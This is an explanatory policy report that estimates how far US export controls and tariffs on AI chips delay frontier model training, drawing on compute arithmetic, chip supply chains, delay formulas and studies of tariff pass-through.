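# How well tariffs and export controls on chips limit who can train frontier AI models

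## What frontier training needs, and what counts as a trade barrier on chips

Trade barriers on AI chips are the taxes and legal restrictions that governments place on trade in the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States is their main source. Since October 2022 it has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in January 2026 it added a tariff on some advanced chips that enter the country. One stated aim is to limit who can train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the export controls as an effort to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can get for developing and deploying such models. Compute here means the computing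 power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips of a standard type.

The idea is plausible because frontier training needs a very large number of chips of a kind that very few companies can make.

### Inside an AI chip

Training and running a model consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does an enormous number of these at once. People also call these chips GPUs, after the graphics processors Nvidia developed them from. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the usual reference point.

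An AI training chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory dies stacked on top of one another, sits beside the logic die, holds the numbers that make up the model and sends them to it. Both rest on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of very fine wires that carry data between them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, notes that a single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want a faster chip put several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

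The links between chips matter almost as much as the chips. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that make it up. In each round, the chips process a batch of data, measure how wrong the model's predictions were, and change each parameter slightly. Developers divide this work so that each group of chips handles part of the data or part of the model, and the groups must exchange results before the next adjustment can begin. If the links are slow, expensive arithmetic units sit idle. According to Epoch AI, frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, and the time lost to communication grows at that scale.

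Running a finished model for users, called inference, is easier to spread across separate machines than training. The parameters no longer change, a single server or a few racks can handle a request, and users' requests don't depend on each other's results. Memory becomes the bigger constraint, because a model generates its answer piece by piece and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for each piece. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, calculates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that an H100 needs about 20 milliseconds to read all of its HBM once. That allows at most about 50 full reads a second, however fast the logic die is.

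Training and inference overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so a chip with plenty of computing power but poor memory can hold back training as well as inference.

### One training run, worked through

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers: how many chips, for how many seconds, at what peak speed, and with what utilisation (the share of the peak that the chips actually deliver). *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a much smaller set of models, uses this formula for its accounting under the EU's AI Act. For 100,000 H100s that run for 90 days at 40% of a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, it gives:

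100,000 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

A single H100 would need more than 24,000 years to do the same work. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion, before networking, buildings and power.

The inputs are reasonable, but other values are possible. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Utilisation varies a good deal. *Thomson* reports 56% in one stage of training and 85% in another, and treats a uniform 30% as the conservative assumption. At 30%, the run above shrinks to 2.3 × 10^26 operations, which is still the same order of magnitude.

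By late 2026, this is no longer a frontier run. In September 2024, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's data had 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the same utilisation, Colossus 2 could finish this run in six days.

Estimates of the largest actual runs are rougher, since developers publish little. Epoch AI's research overview lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nesov puts the 2026 frontier at 1.3 × 10^27 and thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably at that level. A comment under the blog post *My picture of the present in AI* shows how to reach such a number, with 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation and using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An H100 works about twice as fast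 on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. This run has twice as many chips as the worked example, so it performs about four times as many operations.

The training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on Nesov's figure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reported that they were Blackwell chips, which by Nesov's hardware figures each perform roughly 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If we again assume 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run used about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. Both assumptions are guesses, so the result could easily be off by a factor of two. It is still close to Nesov's figure, and a frontier run in 2026 probably takes about four or five times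 the compute of the worked example. That requirement is also rising, since Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

All of these numbers describe only the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that the experiments beforehand also take compute, and that OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The comment with the 200,000-chip estimate assumes a run that draws about 300 megawatts, at a time when a leading company had one to two gigawatts in total. The final run would therefore use roughly 15% to 30% of the company's chips, leaving the rest for experiments and serving users. A developer that could obtain only 200,000 H100s would be much worse off than the companies it was trying to match.

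### Who makes the chips

Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer and, at companies such as Nvidia and AMD, tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Nvidia, the largest designer, accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design chips. Most of these companies own no factories and send their designs to TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, primarily in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the HBM. TSMC and the memory makers depend on specialised equipment. The most complex item is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest features onto silicon and is made only by ASML in the Netherlands.

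This concentration makes trade measures feasible because a government needs to bind only a handful of firms. If thirty companies in fifteen countries made comparable chips, a buyer turned away by one would go to another. The United States has direct authority over Nvidia. It reaches TSMC's output through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. It relies heavily on cooperation with allies to restrict ASML's machines, and several of those allies have their own equipment controls.

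### Tariffs, export controls and equipment controls

A tariff is a tax on imports. It raises the price of chips, but a developer who can pay still gets every chip it orders. A 10% tariff on the $3.4 billion of H100s in the worked run would add $340 million if the buyer bore all of it. The developer might pay it, buy fewer chips, or build its data centre in another country. Who ends up paying depends on the exemptions and on where the chips go next. The US tariff of January 2026 exempts chips for data centres in the United States but applies to chips such as Nvidia's H200 that pass through the country on their way to China.

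An export control forbids sending a product to certain destinations or users, or for certain uses, without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. The exporter applies for the licence. For some products and destinations BIS announces a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal, and for others it decides case by case. A buyer whose supplier cannot get a licence cannot legally buy the product from it at any price. Controls can also restrict exports without banning them. The 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 caps shipments to China relative to US sales, and a later rule on data centres abroad depends on where the customers have their headquarters.

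An equipment control is an export control on the machines that make chips. It doesn't affect this year's chip shipments, but it limits the number and quality of chips a country's own factories can produce in later years. Controls on components such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) work similarly, since a chip designer that can't get memory has no finished product to sell. Epoch AI attributes the separate manufacturing chain behind Huawei's Ascend chips to such controls.

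Export controls on finished chips belong with controls on chipmaking equipment, because cutting off foreign chips gives the restricted country a strong reason to build its own industry, which the equipment controls are meant to slow. Neither takes away chips that a developer already has, and those remain useful for frontier training for some time. For Nvidia's designs since the V100 of 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

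### Counting chips of different kinds

A rule that named particular chips would be easy to get around with a new model number, so US rules set thresholds in total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

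A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers therefore gets the same rating for both, and its maker can't raise the rating merely by quoting the speed for shorter numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for instance, covers chips below 21,000 TPP that also stay under a limit on memory bandwidth.

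Researchers who add up a company's or country's chips mostly use a different unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one H100 on paper. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes 8,000 TPP. Dividing that by the H100's 15,832 TPP gives about 0.5 H100e. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, while the 100,000 chips in the example training run amount to almost 1.6 billion TPP.

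H100e measures only theoretical arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its hardware research, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Two countries with the same H100e total could differ considerably in what they can train or serve.

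### US measures from October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China and expands its equipment controls. |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip controls. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on HBM and on more chipmaking equipment. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. |
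| April 2025 | The government extends the controls to the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| Later in 2025 | The government partly loosens the chip controls on China. |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips for China to case-by-case review. |
| January 2026 | The United States imposes a tariff on some imported advanced chips. |
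| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. |

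## How a higher price or a smaller supply becomes a delay

Tariffs and export controls both leave a developer with less compute. Because compute at the frontier multiplies every year, a shortfall means the developer reaches a given level of compute later. The length of the delay depends on the size of the cut and on how fast compute grows. The size of the cut is harder to estimate than the growth rate, because a developer that loses one source of chips usually has others.

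### Four sources of compute and what they cost

A developer under export controls can import chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in data centres abroad, or buy chips made at home. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up these four sources for the whole country and finds that rented chips are the largest, at a little over a third of the total. If a developer rented a third of its compute and lost all of that third, it would have two thirds left, a cut by a factor of 1.5. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the developer could spend the rent money on the other sources.

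How much that money buys depends on the effective price, meaning what the developer pays for one H100e of useful compute:

effective price = list price × (1 + tariff) × (1 + black-market premium) ÷ useful H100e per chip

The table applies this to chip prices from Epoch AI, which puts the H100 at $25,000. The 25% tariff and the 50% black-market premium are only examples.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip, on paper | Price per H100e |
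|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| H100 with a 25% tariff | $31,250 | 1.00 | $31,250 |
| H100 with a 50% black-market premium | $37,500 | 1.00 | $37,500 |
| H800, Nvidia's first Chinese version of the H100 | $30,000 | 1.00 | $30,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| H20, Nvidia's later chip for China | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |

Based on its specifications, the Ascend 910C costs about as much per unit of compute as an H100, but it performs worse in practice. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that weaker chips fall short of their rated compute because they have slower memory and can't gain speed by using the very low-precision numbers that newer models tolerate. A cluster also needs more of them, so more of the work has to cross the slow links between chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, found that the 910C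 performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That raises its effective price to about $33,000.

Chinese companies bought the H20 in large numbers because of its memory. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users, so its effective price is reasonable for inference even though it is high for training.

Buyers start with the cheapest source. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China. Each source can also supply only a limited number of chips, however much buyers offer. Huawei, for example, can't make more chips than its supply of high-bandwidth memory allows. When one source is closed, developers therefore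 have to pay the higher price of the next cheapest, until that one runs out too.

### From a cut to a delay

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor g every year, and a trade barrier divides it by k from now on. After t years the developer has g^t / k times the amount it would have had today without the barrier. It gets back to that amount when g^t equals k, which gives:

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

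Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's growth rate for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is 2.5× a year. If chips become 25% dearer and the budget is fixed, the developer can buy only 1/1.25 as many, so k is 1.25:

ln(1.25) / ln(2.5) = 0.223 / 0.916 ≈ 0.24 years

If chips make up the whole cost, a 25% rise in their price causes a delay of about three months. If they make up only half, with the rest going to buildings, networking and power, the total cost per chip rises by 12.5% and the delay is about a month and a half. A tenfold cut in chip supply causes a delay of ln(10) / ln(2.5) = 2.303 / 0.916, or about two and a half years. Each further factor of 2.5 adds only one more year, so a hundredfold cut causes a delay of about five years.

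The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | What grows at this rate | Chips 25% dearer, whole cost | Chips 25% dearer, half the cost | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | Computing power that a constant sum buys | 6.7 months | 3.5 months | 5.8 years |
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.9 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 years |
| 4× | OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025 | 1.9 months | 1.0 month | 1.7 years |
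| 5× | Largest training runs since 2020 | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 1.4 years |

The 2.5× rate suits a whole country or industry, and the 5× rate a comparison of the largest runs. Those runs have outpaced chip sales partly because developers train for longer and partly because the leaders take a growing share of the world's chips. Both trends must eventually end. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production. Slower growth would lengthen the delay from every barrier, since a developer that had lost nine tenths of its compute would need more time to regain it.

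### When the formula overstates or understates the delay

The fixed budget is a poor assumption for the richest developers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. A budget that triples every year grows by 25% in about two and a half months. Such a company can pay a 25% tariff and lose no time if the chips are available and its investors agree. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026, more than the tariff in the example, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic likely caused the increase.

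A price rise could hold back smaller developers even where they can buy chips legally, because they have less room in their budgets to absorb it. Denain and Wu found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research compute over about a year. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024.

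The delay also depends on whether the cut lasts. If a developer misses one quarter's deliveries while its purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, it is three months behind at first. A year later, the missing chips are a much smaller share of its stock, and the delay has shrunk to about one month. A lasting tenfold cut keeps the developer two and a half years behind its rival indefinitely, because the rival's stock keeps growing too.

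The gap widens if a barrier slows growth itself, for instance by holding back a country's chip factories. Each year, a developer whose compute doubles annually falls almost three months further behind a rival whose compute grows 2.5-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of slower growth on time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Its projection from OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028, puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The supporting evidence is thin because it comes from two families of models, and the relationship between compute and time horizon flattens somewhat at the top of the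 range.

Better algorithms can shorten the delay considerably. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If a developer can get all of these improvements without doing the research itself, say from published papers, its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 a year, and a tenfold cut delays it by only 1.1 years. The delay is longer for a developer that has to find the improvements itself, because the cut also slows its experiments. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends entirely on a developer's own experiments, and the delay returns to the full two and a half years once the slower research has had its full effect.

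*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains an equivalent result. In its scenario, compute quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late and uses a quarter of the original share has the same research compute at each stage as the full-speed lab had. If compute grows 2.5× a year, a tenfold cut could plausibly cause a delay of about one to two and a half years, depending mostly on how freely ideas spread.

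### Putting scarce chips into one run

A developer short of chips can still attempt a frontier run by diverting the many chips it uses for other work. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users.

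Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for final runs and 90 for everything else. A restricted developer has 10 units in total and uses 4 for final runs. The leader's final runs are then 2.5 times larger, which is a delay of one year if compute for final runs grows 2.5× a year. The delay would be two and a half years if the restricted developer split its compute as the leader does. But the restricted developer has only 6 units left for other research, one-fifteenth of what the leader has.

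A final training run can be small relative to a company's stock of chips. DeepSeek, for example, reported using 2.788 million H800 hours for its V3 model. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which CSIS cites, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 H800s, along with some 40,000 other Nvidia chips of the same generation. The H800s alone could have finished the run in under twelve days.

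Barnett catalogued 36 algorithmic advances used in training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed about half of them on no more than eight H100s. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. I think this conclusion goes too far, because his figures cover only the experiments in published papers.

They leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. The compute used to develop the more demanding advances grew about 2.5-fold a year. A developer can use less compute by copying what the leaders have already shown to work.

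Concentrating chips also has practical limits. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that China's domestic chips are spread across many competing developers. A developer with a third of the chips can do the work of a three-month run in nine months, but Epoch AI calculates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense.

Above all, a developer can make this move only once. Raising the final run's share from 10% to 40% makes that run four times larger, but the largest runs grow that much in about ten months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that China can pool enough chips to match runs on 100,000 GPUs, and possibly several times that, but that pooling fails once a single run needs millions.

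### When chips are sold out

When chips are scarce, a barrier aimed at one developer also affects other buyers. According to Epoch AI, advanced packaging (the step that joins logic dies and memory) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited AI chip production in 2025. Factories can't add much of either at short notice. Because supply is nearly fixed and demand exceeds it, a chip denied to one buyer goes to another that was waiting.

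When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, for example, it required exporters to certify that production for China would not divert foundry capacity from US users. Few sales followed. Nvidia then stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. All About Industries' *Nvidia reportedly halts production of AI chips for China* quotes a person familiar with the plans, who linked the decision to a shortage of the more advanced products.

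Moving compute from China to the United States would delay China much more than it would advance the United States. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If a control moved half of China's share to the United States, China's compute would halve, a delay of about nine months at 2.5× annual growth. US compute would rise by 7%, a gain of less than one month. The gap between them would widen by almost ten months, while the world's total compute stayed the same. Such a control changes who can train a frontier model but does little to reduce the total amount of frontier training.

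Restrictions don't always shift chips from one user to another. If demand is weak, Nvidia may make fewer chips, and over several years lost sales could discourage new factories. A chip refused to a Chinese company may also end up in a Malaysian data centre that rents it to the same company.

Scarcity also affects who bears a tariff, because a seller with a queue of customers has little reason to absorb the tax. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) predicted that extra Chinese demand would compete directly with demand from existing customers, which could let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the 25% charge on H200 sales to China.

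## Tariffs on imported chips and servers

A tariff delays a developer only to the extent that it raises the price the developer pays. That price can rise by less than the tariff if the foreign seller lowers its pre-tariff price to keep the sale.

### Who pays

When a shipment of servers reaches the United States, the customs agency bills the importer of record, the company legally responsible for the shipment, which may be a server maker, a distributor or a cloud company. The importer always pays the duty, but the seller can bear some or all of the cost by cutting its price. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 before a 25% duty. If the seller keeps its price, the duty is $7,500 and the buyer pays $37,500. If the seller cuts its price to $24,000, the duty is $6,000 and the buyer pays $30,000, as before. Tariff pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in the price the importing buyer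 pays, is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

In a competitive market, the split depends on which side can more easily do without the trade. For a small tariff:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If sellers can easily send their goods to another country, supply to the taxing country is very elastic and its buyers bear nearly the whole tariff, but sellers bear more of it when they have idle factories and nowhere else to sell. Because the United States is such a large customer, economists had some reason to expect foreign sellers to lower their prices.

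American importers paid almost all of the tariffs imposed in 2018. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (Amiti, Redding and Weinstein, 2019) used monthly customs records to compare price changes for goods whose tariffs had risen with those for other goods, and found that prices before duty hardly moved. By December 2018, importers were paying $3.2 billion a month in tariffs, and the economy was losing another $1.4 billion a month because buyers changed what they bought.

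Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues reached the same result in *The Return to Protectionism* (2020), which covers tariff increases on about $300 billion of annual imports. The average tariff on these goods rose from 2.6% to 16.6%. Foreign exporters did not lower their prices to offset the increase, so importers paid all of it. Imports of the targeted goods from the targeted countries fell by about 32%.

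*Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) found that a year after a 20% tariff, the importer's price including duty was 18.9% higher. Prices in shops rose far less, because retailers accepted lower margins. The import figure comes from official price surveys that follow the same item over time, whereas customs records give only the average value of the goods in a category, which also changes when buyers switch to better or worse products.

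Steel was an exception. In a 2020 follow-up, Amiti, Redding and Weinstein found that foreign steelmakers had absorbed about half of the tariff after a year.

The tariffs of 2025 were higher and covered far more countries, but the early results are similar. *America's Own Goal* (Hinz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Germany's Kiel Institute of more than 25 million shipment records, found that US buyers bore 96% of the cost. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (Amiti and colleagues, 2026) put the American share at 94% for January to August 2025 and 86% by November, so foreign sellers may slowly be absorbing more of the cost. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez, who track daily prices at large US retailers, found that only about a fifth to a quarter of the tariff had been passed on to shoppers by the autumn of 2025.

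### Are AI chips like ordinary goods?

These studies contain almost no direct evidence on AI servers, because the government exempted the servers from tariffs. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, a 2025 essay, calculated that the exemption for computers had already saved importers between $8.9 billion and $19.2 billion that year, depending on the rate they would otherwise have paid.

Future customs data will also be hard to interpret, because a study based on average values could easily mistake a shift to more powerful servers for a rise in the price of the same servers. The number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). The paper is from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology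 companies including Amazon, Google and Meta.

Theory doesn't settle how much of a tariff buyers would pay either, because the answer depends on how demand responds to price. Nvidia's large profit margin gives it room to absorb a tariff. Suppose a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make, which matches the company's gross margin of 75%. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, Nvidia earns the most under a 25% tariff by cutting its price to $24,750. The buyer then pays about $30,900 including the tariff, only 3% more than before. But if each 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage, Nvidia earns the most by keeping its price at $30,000, and the buyer pays the full 25% extra. Nobody outside the company knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

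Both calculations assume that Nvidia can vary its output, which it can't do quickly while packaging and memory are scarce. Suppose instead that the number of chips is fixed, that the price already balances supply and demand, and that every buyer has a fixed budget. If US buyers account for 72% of spending on chips, in line with the US share of AI compute, a 25% US tariff lowers the price before duty to:

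0.72 / 1.25 + 0.28 = 0.856

The seller cuts its price by 14.4%, so with a 25% tariff US buyers pay only 7% more than before (0.856 × 1.25 = 1.07). They buy 6.5% fewer chips, and buyers in other countries buy 17% more. The seller absorbs most of the tariff because it could not sell so many chips elsewhere at the old price.

In 2026, Nvidia had more customers than it could supply at the existing price, so it could have passed the whole tariff on to them. Its suppliers have no spare capacity, whereas foreign steelmakers did, so steel is a poor comparison. Buyers also cannot get similar chips from an untaxed country, because nearly all of them come from Taiwan. The best assumption is therefore that buyers would pay nearly all of the tariff while the shortage lasts. After that, Nvidia would probably absorb a larger share than sellers of ordinary goods did.

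Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which are in a similar position to the retailers in the studies. A cloud company with a long, fixed-price contract might have to absorb the tariff. New contracts would protect developers less, since rental prices were already rising in 2026.

### The duty of January 2026

The tariff now in force rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The order appears in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It has imposed a 25% duty since 15 January 2026 on a very narrow set of chips and on the computers and parts that contain them. A chip is covered if it falls within one of two bands:

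| Total processing performance (TPP) | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

A White House fact sheet named these two chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. The H100 has the same processing performance as the H200 but slower memory, so it falls outside the first band. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at roughly 40,000 TPP, are far above both bands.

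Covered chips are exempt from the duty if they are for use in a US data centre, which the order defines as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. That is enough power for about 67,000 H100s, at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip implied by the 300-megawatt training run described earlier. Chips for a smaller data centre need one of the other exemptions, which cover repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The commerce secretary can add more exemptions.

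The chips still subject to the duty are mostly bound for other countries. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as falling on products not intended for use in the United States. H200s sold to China under licence must pass through the United States for testing, and they owe the duty when they enter. The order rules out drawback, the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods, so the government collects 25% of the chip's declared value on a sale to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the charge is an import duty. Bloomberg's *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (Clifford, 2026) links the duty to the government's deal with Nvidia.

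For a Chinese developer, this duty could raise the price of a legal H200 by up to 25%. Few H200 sales have gone ahead, so the duty has had little effect on Chinese training and can't have raised much money.

The tariff has had an even smaller effect on American developers. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers brought $143.2 billion of computer processing units into the country in the first half of 2026, largely without paying the tariff. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion. Hsiao credits the data centre exemption, but many of these machines would have escaped the tariff anyway because it covers only narrow bands of chips. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell chips, which would not be taxed under the January order even if the exemption ended. To slow frontier training in the United States,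 a tariff would have to cover more chips and drop the exemption.

### Two proposals for a wider tariff

The January order announced such a tariff as a possible second phase, with "significant" duties on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips, and relief for companies that invest in American production. The commerce secretary was to report on the market for data centre chips by 1 July 2026. The report was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

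In the same week, POLITICO reported, citing eight unnamed sources, that the government was considering duties on laptops, games consoles and data centre servers. Officials had said privately that the January exemptions might not carry over, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured letting each company import chips duty-free in proportion to the production it had pledged to build in the United States. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that he said publicly a few days later that companies producing in the country would pay nothing and that others should expect tariffs. In late October, CCIA described the data centre exemption as still under review.

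The other proposal uses Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that justified action. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the draft ceilings, including 15% for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, 18% for Malaysia and 35% for Vietnam. None of these tariffs is in effect, and written comments are open until 5 January 2027.

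The draft tariff on Taiwanese goods exempts those that matter most for AI. The exclusions cover servers, processing units, network switches and chips, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, a Taiwanese news article (羅, 2026). Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers that arrive separately are excluded only if they are for civil aircraft. Although the policy is meant to bring manufacturing home, a complete rack of AI servers from Taiwan would therefore enter free of this tariff, while a company that imported the parts and assembled the rack in Texas would pay on some of them. The Trade Representative has made no finding yet on Mexico, which shipped $80 billion of servers to the United States in 2025, close to Taiwan's $86 billion.

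### The CCIA estimate

CCIA estimated in October that a 25% tariff on chips and servers, with no exemption for data centres, would cost about $180 billion a year. It also estimated that the tariff would put $900 billion of planned US data centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, along with 474,000 jobs. CCIA's members would pay much of the tariff, and the association is campaigning to keep and widen the exemption.

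The method is easiest to follow in an earlier version, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026). It begins with the effective tax on a data centre. Computing equipment makes up 78% of the cost, the United States imports about 80% of that equipment, and the rate is 25%:

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

It then assumes how much investment each kind of builder would cancel, delay beyond the period or move abroad:

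| Builder | Share of planned spending | Share of that spending affected | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
| Developers relying on debt, such as Stargate and CoreWeave | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

CCIA's June estimate was a fifth of $2.25 trillion, which is $450 billion over five years, or $90 billion a year. Its October estimate of $900 billion implies a total of about $4.5 trillion if the affected share is the same. The estimate doubled because companies now plan to build more. CCIA had no new evidence about how they respond to tariffs.

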